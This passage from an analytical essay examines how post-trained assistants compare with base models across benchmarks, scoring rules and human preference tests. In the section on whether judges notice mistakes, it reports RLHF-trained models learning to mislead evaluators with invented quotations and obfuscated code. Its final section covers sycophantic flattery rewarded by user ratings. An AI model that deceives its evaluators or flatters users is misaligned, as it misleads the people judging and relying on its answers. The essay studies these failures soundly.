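| OpenAI's own staff | almost all | 99.8% |

Agent work would make up very little of a mixture that counted each individual user once, but most of one that counted the tokens organizations receive. What is counted matters even within chat, since Anthropic found that a typical work conversation about building an app uses more than 15 times as many tokens as one that ends in an explanation.

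### Applying the old average to new work

Ouyang and colleagues call code a "tiny minority" of their training data, and their test had no agent tasks. A new kind of work that takes up a share q of the mixture changes the average to

W_new = (1 − q) W_old + q w_new.

The study offers no value for w_new, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. Even if InstructGPT's 85% still held for everything else, the new average could lie anywhere in these ranges:

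| Share of new work | For comparison | Possible overall win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | Programming in consumer ChatGPT messages | 81.4% to 85.6% |
| 35% | Coding on Claude | 55.3% to 90.3% |
| 50% | Programming tokens on OpenRouter | 42.5% to 92.5% |
| 63.3% | Codex tokens in organizations | 31.2% to 94.5% |

For a base model like GPT-3 given only a bare instruction, the true value on agent work is probably near the top of the range. An agent has to issue commands in an exact format, read the results and stop when the task is done, and a model that starts continuing the document instead would fail early. This is a guess about w_new, and the 85% provides no evidence for it.

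Images raise the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia accounts for 7.8% of ChatGPT messages, but GPT-3 worked only with text.

A preference between two answers may also be the wrong thing to average for such work. OpenAI's labelers read single replies of at most about 1,000 tokens. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold between the start of 2026 and June. Someone judging the result of such a task would have to run the software or check the analysis, and could reject a well-written report because the program it describes doesn't work.

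## Results for generation, question answering, classification and extraction

Tests on public datasets can compare an assistant with its base model on one kind of task at a time, which OpenAI's overall win rates can't do. In most of these tests, a program scores the answers against known solutions, so judges' taste doesn't affect the comparison. But the program may mark a correct answer wrong if it isn't in the expected form, and base models and assistants tend to write answers in different forms.

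### InstructGPT's scores on public datasets

Ouyang and colleagues also ran GPT-3 and InstructGPT on standard academic datasets. The scores date from 2022, but they are worth a close look because they come from the same two models as the 85% win rate. Each cell gives the score of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, then that of InstructGPT:

| Dataset | What the model has to do | Metric | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
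|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Label a snippet of text as positive or negative | Accuracy | 89.8 → 90.0 | 94.4 → 93.8 |
| RTE | Decide whether a passage implies a statement | Accuracy | 56.3 → 66.8 | 61.4 → 76.5 |
| WSC | Find the noun that a pronoun refers to | Accuracy | 74.0 → 73.1 | 79.8 → 78.8 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most sensible continuation | Accuracy | 78.1 → 80.7 | 79.1 → 82.0 |
| QuAC | Answer a series of questions about a passage | F1 | 42.6 → 41.6 | 45.4 → 47.0 |
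| SQuAD v2 | Answer a question from a passage, or state that the answer is missing | F1 | 64.3 → 59.9 | 69.8 → 69.9 |
| DROP | Answer a question that needs counting or comparing figures in a passage | F1 | 27.5 → 15.2 | 35.3 → 33.3 |
| WMT 2015 | Translate French into English | BLEU | 38.9 → 34.3 | 39.9 → 36.8 |

Accuracy is the percentage of correct choices. F1 and BLEU measure how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer.

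Without examples in the prompt, InstructGPT scored higher on three of the datasets in this table and GPT-3 on five. With examples, each scored higher on four. These results are much closer than an 85% win rate would suggest. Several of the differences are also too small to mean anything. InstructGPT trails by one question out of 104 on WSC and leads by two snippets out of 872 on SST.

### Classification

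Training made no difference to sentiment labeling at the largest size. In the smaller models it made an enormous difference, but only when the prompt contained no examples:

| Size | GPT-3, zero-shot | InstructGPT, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | InstructGPT, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 59.2% | 81.2% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| 6 billion | 61.6% | 90.1% | 93.0% | 92.3% |
| 175 billion | 89.8% | 90.0% | 94.4% | 93.8% |

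Fifteen labeled examples improved the results of the two smaller GPT-3 models slightly more than InstructGPT's training did. The researchers took the label to which a model gave the higher probability, so the models didn't have to write anything, and GPT-3's 59% can't be the result of rambling answers. More likely, the instruction alone did too little to make the small models base their choice of label on the text. Someone with thousands of texts to sort can easily supply fifteen examples, and would then have gained nothing on this task from InstructGPT.

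On RTE, the entailment task, examples widened the gap instead of closing it. InstructGPT got 29 more of the 277 questions right than GPT-3 without examples and 42 more with them. InstructGPT may have benefited from training on similar tasks. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) points out that instruction tuning on one inference task probably helps with others, so it calls a direct comparison with a base model that has seen only a few examples unfair. InstructGPT's reward model did start from a version of GPT-3 trained on several public datasets, including one for entailment, though Ouyang and colleagues found similar results with other starting points. The largest GPT-3 may also have been unusually bad at this dataset. It scored lower than the 6-billion-parameter GPT-3, and at that smaller size InstructGPT led by only 11 questions without examples and 4 with them.

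A more recent comparison covers six open base models and their post-trained versions. For *Represented but misread*, the models had to judge whether German texts were by a human or an AI. The texts were chat messages, newspaper segments and summaries of textbook chapters. The study measures sensitivity, which for this task is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of AI texts that a model calls AI, F is the share of human texts that it calls AI, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A model that guesses has a d′ of 0, whichever answer it favors. A negative value means that it is more likely to call a human text AI than an AI text.

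Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average. For an unbiased judge, a fall from 0.34 to 0 would reduce accuracy from about 57% to 50%. The base models' d′ had little room to fall, since their answers were already poor and often put the texts in the wrong order. Simple classifiers based on word sequences separated the two groups of texts well, so the texts contained enough information to tell the groups apart.

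The same study found the opposite effect on a second task, judging whether a statement containing a negation is true. Several base models did badly on this task, and post-training corrected their answers.

A training experiment in the study suggests why post-training can either help or hurt classification. When the researcher added 2,000 correctly labeled authorship judgments of news texts to the fine-tuning data and changed nothing else, the model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages, but it ranked chat messages the wrong way round. Post-training seems to help with a classification task when its data push the answers in the right direction for that task, and there is no reason to expect this for every set of labels a user might invent.

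### Answering from a supplied text

InstructGPT's worst result in the table is on DROP, where its zero-shot score was little more than half of GPT-3's. Much of this loss probably comes from the scoring. To compute F1, a program takes the precision P, which is the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, and the recall R, which is the share of the reference's words that are in the answer. Then

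F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

One DROP passage gives the age distribution of a city's population, and the question is which age group had the second most people. The reference answer is "25 to 44". If a model writes "The second most populous age group was 25 to 44", the answer is correct, but only three of its ten words are in the reference, so precision is 0.3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.46. The wrong answer "18 to 24" gets 0.33 because it shares the word "to" with the reference. Real scoring programs are a bit more refined, for example in how they treat articles and numbers, but they still take off points for extra words, so an assistant that has learned to answer in full sentences will lose points.

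OpenAI's program also cut off every sampled answer at the first line break. This helped GPT-3 by removing the extra text whenever it answered and then started inventing the next question. An assistant that wrote an introductory line and put the answer underneath would have lost the answer.

The few-shot results support this explanation. When the prompt included four example passages with short answers, InstructGPT's deficit on DROP shrank from 12.3 points to 1.9, and its deficit on SQuAD v2 disappeared. The supervised model, before any reinforcement learning, scored 15.8 on DROP without examples and 35.9 with them, slightly more than GPT-3. Four examples can show a model how long an answer should be, but they can hardly restore a lost ability to read passages. The QuAC result also fits, because QuAC prompts contain earlier questions and answers from the same conversation. Even the "zero-shot"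 version therefore shows the expected form of an answer, and InstructGPT was only one point behind on it.

Wrong answers may still account for some of the loss, since the scores alone don't distinguish them from long answers. The version of InstructGPT fine-tuned without pretraining text scored only 27.8 on DROP, even with examples in the prompt.

The result reversed when people judged the answers. On customers' tasks of this kind, labelers found less made-up content in InstructGPT's answers. The two measurements are compatible because a full sentence taken faithfully from the passage scores badly on F1 but well with a human checker. Human judgment is closer to what most users want, though a company that feeds the answers straight into a database would care about F1.

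### Questions without a supplied text

InstructGPT's largest gain was on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions such as "Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?" Specially trained models judged whether each answer was true and whether it was also informative. The researchers used three prompts: one with six example questions and answers, one with an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, and one with both.

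| Prompt | True, GPT-3 → InstructGPT | True and informative, GPT-3 → InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Six examples | 28.4% → 71.2% | 25.1% → 68.9% |
| Instruction | 57.0% → 81.5% | 22.6% → 49.4% |
| Both | 43.8% → 61.0% | 24.2% → 31.5% |

GPT-3 had examples in the first prompt and still gave a true and informative answer to only a quarter of the questions, so a lack of examples doesn't explain its low score. The size of InstructGPT's lead is much less certain than its direction. The lead in the right-hand column is 44 points with one prompt and 7 with another. When the prompt invited the reply "I have no comment", which counts as true but uninformative, InstructGPT gave many more answers of that kind. The benchmark also includes some questions chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong. On the rest, the improvement was a couple of points smaller.

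Assistants also score higher than base models, though by a smaller margin, on the benchmark in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025). It tests whether models can give accurate statistics about the US population, such as how common diabetes is among people of a given age and income, and takes the true figures from large surveys. A typical question is whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, with the options "A. yes" and "B. no". The researchers take the probability that the model gives to each letter and rescale the two to add up to 1. In their illustration, 0.01 for A and 0.03 for B become an estimate of 25% for "yes". They average over different orders of the options because a model may favor the letter A regardless of the answer it stands for.

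The score compares the model's error with that of an uninformed guess:

S = 100 × max(1 − D_model / D_guess, 0),

where D is the distance from the true distribution. A perfect model scores 100, and one that does no better than the guess scores 0.

One study compared five assistants with their base models on 94 of the harder tasks, which combine two to five characteristics of a person. The models came from the Mistral, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek families and had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Each assistant's overall score matched or exceeded its base model's. On a number of tasks, the base model scored zero and the assistant scored above zero. Losses were less common and occurred in the DeepSeek and Gemma pairs.

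Plečko and colleagues nevertheless conclude that instruction tuning makes no substantial difference, and the small gaps in scores support them. The best open assistants averaged only 17 out of 100 on the harder tasks when they answered by letter, and scores can't fall below zero, so no base model can have been more than 17 points behind the best of them by that method. But a base model that spreads its probability evenly over the letters scores exactly zero, whatever information it has about diabetes, so a rise from zero could mean that the assistant uses the letters properly rather than that it has better statistics.

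### Answers that a program can't read

Reading off the probabilities of the answer options gives a base model a large advantage, because it can't fail by writing something other than one of those options. In the marijuana illustration, the model puts 96% of its probability on words other than A or B, which this method ignores. If the model had to write its answer, it would usually produce something that a scoring program couldn't interpret, and most programs count that as wrong.

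If a scoring program can read a share r of a model's answers and the model scores s on those, the model's measured score is r × s. In an invented example, a base model scores 60 on its readable answers but only 70% are readable, while an assistant scores 55 and 98% are readable. The measured scores are 42 and about 54, so the assistant seems well ahead even though the base model does better on the answers that can be read. These scores are useful to someone who will run the model's answers through a rigid program of their own, but not to someone who wants to know which model understands the task better.

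One way to reduce this problem is to test base models in two formats and report the better result, as *OPEN-1B* (2026) does on most multiple-choice datasets. The model either picks a letter or rates the text of each possible answer as a continuation of the question. The letter format can hide a small model's knowledge. After its main pretraining, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 26.9% in that format on MMLU, a four-option exam where guessing gives 25%.

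Another way is to put examples in the prompt. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compares the training stages of Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B on open-ended prompts, and gives the base models three examples because these models "tend to be unstable" when asked directly. Models also copy the examples' layout, so the study uses two versions of the examples, one with the original lists and bold type and one without. Otherwise, a difference between a base model and an assistant might only reflect the examples' formatting.

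Evaluation settings, such as the prompt template, can affect scores more than the training under study. Ettinger and colleagues note that in research on reinforcement learning, correcting the prompt template has sometimes improved scores more than the reinforcement learning did. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* that the assistant's advantage in mathematics depends heavily on the evaluation settings.

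A more tolerant scoring rule brings its own bias. In *Agents-K1*, Cao, Zhan and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers to multi-step questions in two ways. The first rule accepts any answer that contains the reference text, and the second has a language model, GPT-4o-mini, decide. On the 2WikiMultiHopQA dataset, an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 33.6% and GPT-3.5 scored 28.7% by the first rule, but they scored 16.2% and 31.0% by the second. Text matching accepts a long answer that mentions the right name among several wrong ones, and rejects a correct paraphrase. (GPT-3.5 and the judge both come from OpenAI, which may have helped GPT-3.5 a little.) These two models aren't a base model and its assistant, but the results show that the ranking of two models can depend on the scoring rule.

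### Extraction

The form of the answer probably matters most in extraction, because the output usually goes to another program. Extraction is also usually scored with F1, counting items instead of words. If a text names four companies and a model lists three of them plus one that isn't there, precision and recall are both 0.75, and so is F1. A base model that lists all four correctly and then continues with companies from an imaginary next document loses precision for every extra name.

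The closest task to extraction in InstructGPT's table is SQuAD v2, where the answers are phrases from the passage. InstructGPT did worse than its base model there without examples in the prompt, and the two tied when examples were included. Ouyang and colleagues didn't test extracting names or the relations between them.

Cao and colleagues did, on ten datasets with 12,078 test items, but their results answer a different question. They call their starting model a "base", as people often do for whatever model they train further, and it is in fact Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which is already an assistant. They trained it with reinforcement learning on extraction. The reward came from fixed rules that checked the format, the validity of the JSON (a standard format for structured data) and the F1 score, with no human preferences involved. Average F1 rose from 53.2 to 56.5:

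| Task | Assistant before extra training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Names, five datasets unlike the training data | 57.3 | 60.4 |
| Names, three datasets similar to the training data | 68.0 | 72.8 |
| Relations, two datasets | 20.5 | 22.3 |

Ordinary post-training left the assistant with much room for improvement. It was poor at identifying relations, such as which method a paper applies to which problem, and a short run of specialized training raised its score on names by several points. The experiment didn't include the Qwen3 model before post-training, so it can't show how much of the assistant's starting score came from post-training.

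### Generation

Open-ended writing has no single right answer to compare with, so researchers need either a judge or a narrower definition of success. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) chose a narrower definition in *How2Everything*. They collected 351,000 step-by-step procedures from web pages and set aside 7,000 for testing, spread evenly over 14 topics from cooking to law. A model receives a goal, a list of materials and the number of steps, and writes the procedure. A judge model with 8 billion parameters then checks for any failure serious enough to prevent the goal. In one example, a model explained how to sell a share in a jointly owned apartment but left out the 30 days the seller must give the co-owners to respond, so the whole answer failed.

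The score is the percentage of procedures without such a failure. Chang and colleagues tested five pairs from the Olmo series:

| Model | Base | Assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2, 1 billion | 6.4 | 6.0 | −0.4 |
| Olmo 2, 7 billion | 22.3 | 27.4 | +5.1 |
| Olmo 2, 32 billion | 35.5 | 40.6 | +5.1 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 24.9 | 30.2 | +5.3 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 38.3 | 43.2 | +4.9 |

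With 7,000 procedures, chance alone would rarely produce a 5-point difference, but it could explain the smallest model's small loss. The gain is steady across four models of different sizes and generations.

This comparison is better controlled than most. Every model got the same three examples, and assistants also got a slightly more explicit instruction. In early trials, the judge gave higher scores to wordier versions of the same procedure, so the prompt limited each step to one concise sentence. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2, the average length rose only from 90 to 96 tokens, so wordiness is unlikely to explain a 5-point difference. Errors of form, such as repeated steps or the wrong number of them, had also leveled off early in pretraining, long before the scores stopped rising.

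The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 80.5% of a sample, while individual annotators agreed with the others 85% to 89% of the time. Random mistakes by the judge would tend to shrink the measured difference between two models, but a bias toward assistants' style would inflate it.

The last phase of training for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 base model raised its score from 10.4 to 22.3, more than twice the five-point gain from post-training. General post-training is also not very efficient at teaching this skill. When Chang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the task, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B improved from 27.3 to 37.9.

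The base model leads when good writing is defined as matching the style of human authors. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models the first 500 words of texts from a varied collection of British English and compared the continuations with what the human authors had written next. They measured style on six scales from corpus linguistics, computed from 67 features such as pronouns and verb tenses. One scale runs from involved, conversational prose to dense information, and another from narrative to non-narrative. For each scale, they divided the average difference between the model's text and the author's by the standard error of the difference between the two halves of the human texts, because a human author's style also changes within a text. The overall score is the square root of the sum of the six squared results, and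 a lower score means a closer match.

The best model overall was a base model, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Most models moved the texts towards dense information and explicit reference. The assistants needed an instruction to continue in the same style, because without one they tended to summarize the text, rate it or answer questions in it. The test suits a base model about as well as OpenAI's customer prompts suited InstructGPT, since the model only has to do what it learned in pretraining. A novelist who wants the next page in their own voice and a shop owner who wants an advertisement from a one-line description are both asking for generation, but may well need different models.

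On French-to-English translation, another generation task, InstructGPT's BLEU score was 4.6 points below GPT-3's without examples and 3.2 points below with them. Unlike on SQuAD v2, examples closed only a small part of the gap. BLEU measures how closely the words and their order match a reference translation, so a freer translation scores lower even if a reader would prefer it.

### Where the advantage is well measured

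Published scores for open pipelines mostly compare one post-trained version of a model with another, although these pipelines should be the best source for all four task types because outsiders can download a model after every stage. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B an average over 12 benchmarks of 69.3 after supervised fine-tuning, 69.8 after DPO and 72.0 after reinforcement learning. Between the first and last of these stages, changes on single benchmarks ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 9. The comparison doesn't include the base model. Ettinger and colleagues did score it, but they used tests designed for base models and a different set for the assistants, so a reader can't simply subtract one average from the other.

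The choice of tests is also uneven. *PostTrainBench* (2026), in which AI agents try to turn small base models into better ones, lists four base models with their official assistants. Two mathematics tests make up 32% of its overall score, difficult science questions 22% and a writing test 9%. The benchmark has no test of text classification or extraction.

The evidence for the assistant's advantage is strongest for generating text from a description. The advantage appears on both customers' prompts and the how-to procedures, which used different judges and models, and the base models had examples to follow in the how-to comparison. On questions that invite a false answer, the 2022 gain is large with two of three prompts, but it was measured in only one model family. The many classification results mostly show that an assistant can do without examples. On questions about a supplied text, the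 evidence here is limited to the GPT-3 family, where InstructGPT did better according to human checkers but not on automatic scores. The evidence is weakest for extraction, with one loosely related dataset from 2022 and a 2026 experiment that started with an assistant.

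## What it means for people to prefer an answer

In a preference test, a judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The chance that the judge picks a particular answer depends on the prompt, the judge, the judge's instructions and the time available. A win rate averages those chances over the whole test. OpenAI's 85% win rate measures which answers paid contractors picked, not whether those answers were correct, honest or helpful to the person who asked.

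Correctness doesn't depend on a judge's opinion; a program, for example, either passes its tests or fails them. Usefulness depends on what the person who asked does with the answer, which a judge usually doesn't see. Honesty is the hardest to measure. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model whose statements match what it "believes", but they had no way to find that out, so they measured truthfulness instead, meaning whether the statements agree with the facts.

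People can prefer an answer that is still poor, as a sample from the InstructGPT paper shows. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, GPT-3 wrote that the pumpkin, being a strong magnet, would pull the cannonball in. InstructGPT wrote that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, listed factors such as the cannonball's weight, and offered several possibilities, including that the pumpkin would be obliterated. Almost any judge would prefer InstructGPT's answer, but it is still poor because the pumpkin would almost certainly explode, and the hedging doesn't show that the model was uncertain. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the hedging came partly from their own instructions, which told labelers to reward epistemic humility.

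### From "preferred" to "better"

People often argue that an assistant's answers are better because people prefer them. The argument needs at least five premises:

1. The judges' choices are stable enough to measure something.
2. The judges want what the people asking want.
3. The judges notice the mistakes that matter.
4. The judges respond to content, or to presentation only where it improves the answer.
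5. All this stays true once developers train a model to win such comparisons.

Each of these is partly true, and some hold much better in comparisons between a base model and an assistant than in comparisons between two good assistants.

### How stable the choices are

OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and the second group, who produced no training data, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. These figures are moderate, since two people choosing at random would agree half the time. They are about the same as the 73% agreement among researchers in an earlier project on summaries.

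An agreement rate of 73% can come about in quite different ways. If every labeler independently picks the more popular answer with probability a, two labelers agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²,

which is 72.6% when a is about 84%. But all labelers might instead agree on 45% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, which gives the same rate. In the first case there is nearly always a better answer and people sometimes miss it. In the second, more than half of the pairs have no better answer at all. Since one labeler usually judged each comparison, the data can't show which prompts people disagreed about.

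But random disagreement can't explain InstructGPT's lead, because it pulls a win rate towards 50%. If labelers picked the better answer 84% of the time, a model that was better on every prompt would win only 84% of its comparisons. InstructGPT's 85% is at that limit, so labelers were probably more consistent when one answer came from GPT-3 than they were in general. That would make sense, since most training comparisons were between answers from similar models.

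*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found a stranger kind of instability in people's preferences. Fifty people each chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. On four trials per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice the switch in 91% of these 200 trials. One participant had chosen an answer that mentioned the planet Venus in explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

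This is better evidence about people's memory of a choice than about the choice itself, because the participants no longer had the two answers side by side. Still, it means researchers should be wary of labelers' explanations. The choices weren't very stable either. Participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, while the dataset's own researchers and annotators had agreed 63% of the time.

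### Whose wishes the judges know

OpenAI's labelers had to guess what a customer wanted, and they couldn't see where the answer would be used. Ouyang and colleagues add that a customer's wishes may conflict with those of the people who use the customer's product. For example, a company might want a chatbot that keeps people on its site as long as possible.

Public arenas close part of this gap, because the person who asks the question also judges the answers. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the French government opened in October 2024. Visitors type any prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, can continue the conversation, and vote. They are unpaid and need no account, and by February 2026 they had cast more than 250,000 votes. The voters are self-selected, and the site is used heavily in schools and universities. The paper presents the ranking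 as a record of preference, not of performance on particular tasks.

Even in an arena, people vote after reading an answer and before acting on it. Someone who asks how to fix a leaking pipe votes for the more convincing instructions before trying them, and the vote doesn't change if the repair fails.

### Whether judges notice mistakes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran the best-known test of whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing. They used two tasks with known solutions. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They used 250 questions to compare each model before and after reinforcement learning, and asked people whether its output was correct. The 35 judges of the arguments were mostly teachers, writers, editors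 or students and had three minutes per question. Ten programming students judged the programs, and they had ten minutes for each and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
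| Questions, reward model trained on votes from a public arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a different mix of questions. People also spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't trying less hard.

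The trained models had become better at persuading judges. One invented quotations full of economic statistics to support a wrong answer about academic journals, and a judge agreed because of the statistics. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges resorted to running a few tests of their own. One program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the judge's first test.

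When Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward, accuracy rose and the model misled people far less often. This suggests that the choice of reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

The judges, though, had only three minutes with passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people need around a quarter of an hour to read, so they had to rely on the model's argument. The programming reward only imitated how people check code and contained no human feedback. Both starting models had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment compares two stages of post-training, not a base model with an assistant. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on unstable rewards, contrasts the 9.4-point rise in approval with a 1.8-point fall in correctness, but with 250 questions, a fall of that size is indistinguishable from no change.

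Experts also prefer answers for reasons other than safety. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analyzed 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians, who also scored answers for accuracy and harmlessness from −2 to +2. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, received a failing score for harmlessness (−1 or −2) in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 6.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, which came second from last in preference. The models didn't all answer the same cases, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two. Preference was a poor guide to safety, but the two weren't opposed, since the second most preferred model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a low failure rate of 7.2%.

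The premise is better supported when InstructGPT is compared with GPT-3. A judge needs little time or expertise to see that a model has continued a recipe when someone wanted a shopping list. InstructGPT's lower rate of made-up content is weaker evidence for the premise, because labelers counted it themselves and would have missed whatever fooled them.

### Length and formatting

People tend to vote for the longer answer. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each post-trained the same base model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, for up to six days. Visitors to a conference and a website then compared the resulting assistants without knowing which was which. NVIDIA's assistant version, NVIDIA Instruct, joined on the third day. The base model was not included, so the votes only compare assistants with each other.

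Voters picked a winner between answers of unequal length 999 times, and they chose the longer one 72% of the time. The longer answer won 57% of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. A fifth of the lowest-rated model's answers were under 150 characters.

The people in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) first filled in a survey about what they valued in AI answers and then rated some. Length had more weight in their ratings than any other feature, although the survey never mentioned it. They were at least partly aware of this. In their comments, 32% praised detail and 12% praised brevity, and people who more often asked for shorter answers gave length less weight.

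The largest of these studies used the French arena. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed about 127,000 votes on 116 models and measured several features of presentation at once. The table shows what a difference of one standard deviation in each feature goes with, after allowing for the other features and for which models wrote the answers:

| Feature | Change in the odds of winning | An even contest becomes |
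|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headers | +6.8% | 51.6% |

These effects are small. Longer answers also tend to have more bold text and more lists, so it is unclear how much each feature contributes. When the analysis left out length and language, the figure for bold text was 20.4% on the same votes. In a separate analysis of formatting alone, bold text mattered much more in conversations with a single question (+30.1%) than in longer ones (+7.4%). Voters in longer conversations may have had more information to judge by, but they also chose whether to continue, so the two groups could differ in other ways.

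### How a regression separates style from the rest

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced the usual correction for a large English-language arena. An ordinary arena ranking gives each model a strength β and assumes that the log-odds of A beating B equal β_A − β_B. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and it has the same form as the formula for InstructGPT's reward model. Style control adds a term:

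log-odds(A beats B) = β_A − β_B + γz.

Here z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how strongly votes go with that difference. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the total for both answers, then rescaled. Before rescaling, a 20-token difference comes to 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. Enough votes make it possible to estimate γ and all the strengths together, because the same model sometimes writes the longer answer and sometimes the shorter one.

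To see what this could do to a result like InstructGPT's, start with a win rate of 85%, or odds of 5.67 to 1. The natural logarithm of 5.67 is 1.73. Suppose that the style term accounts for 0.80 of this. The remaining 0.93 converts back to a win rate of

1 / (1 + e^(−0.93)) ≈ 72%.

The 72% is a prediction for two answers with the same style. The 0.80 is invented and would be a large effect. In the second round of voting in *RSI Arena*, a difference of one standard deviation in length had an effect of 0.39, so length alone would have to differ by about two standard deviations to produce 0.80. Ouyang and colleagues didn't adjust their win rates for style, and it isn't obvious which model an adjustment would help, because a base model that fails to stop also writes long answers.

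The adjustment can change rankings of assistants considerably. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini dropped below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, NVIDIA Instruct led the best agent-trained model by 1,182 points to 1,161, which means it would be expected to win 53% of the votes between them. With style control the two were almost level, at 1,094 and 1,095. The full adjustment by Zilinskas and colleagues moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. GPT-OSS 120B, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

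A regression can only adjust for features that someone has measured. Arena, which runs the English-language site, later added a similar control for sentiment and warned that a positive tone might be correlated with better answers. Li and colleagues give the same warning about length. A step-by-step solution to a reasoning problem is longer than the answer alone, and may also be more likely to be right.

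### When style is part of the quality

One objection to the style evidence is that good presentation makes an answer better. Headings help a reader find the relevant step, a worked explanation is easier to check than a number alone, and an answer may be longer because it includes a warning that the shorter one left out. If so, controlling for style removes some of the difference in quality that it is meant to isolate.

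Zilinskas and colleagues tested this indirectly by comparing the French rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. If formatting only distracted voters, adjusting the rankings for it should have brought them closer to the benchmarks, but it didn't. The rank correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. These differences are within the margin of error, so they don't show that adjustment makes a ranking worse, but there is no sign that it makes one better.

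The clinicians' votes can be read in a similar way. Surface features explained slightly more of their choices than the ratings for accuracy and harmlessness did, but the "surface" group included the clinicians' own ratings of clarity and completeness as well as length. A doctor who prefers the more complete answer may be responding to substance.

The second stage of *RSI Arena* supports the same conclusion. Huang and colleagues gave each agent the votes on its own model and three more days of training. The median answer from the model with the very short answers grew from 61 tokens to 508, and the model's gap to NVIDIA Instruct shrank from 207 points to 35 even with style control. Style control should have removed most of that gain if the extra words were padding, though it may have underestimated the effect of length at such extremes. Another model gained 98 points with no real change in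 length. Across the ten models, though, changes in human ratings had no clear relation to changes in benchmark scores.

Presentation is useful when it makes an answer easier to check, but it can also make an answer look easy to check when it isn't. In Wen's experiment, invented quotations looked like evidence to the judges. To tell real ease of checking from apparent ease, researchers would have to show people the same content with and without the formatting and record both their votes and the errors they catch. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend randomizing presentation this way when collecting votes.

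### Agreement and flattery as rewards

A measurement can become less accurate once someone trains a model to score well on it. OpenAI used the same kind of judgment to train InstructGPT and to grade it, so a taste that nearly everyone has would have shaped the model's answers and then raised their scores. The second group of labelers would have shared that taste, so their ratings couldn't reveal its effect.

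People probably prefer answers that agree with them. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes Sharma and colleagues' analysis of a public set of Anthropic's preference data. Human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training a model to satisfy such preferences sometimes made it less truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. The company attributed the flattery partly to a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

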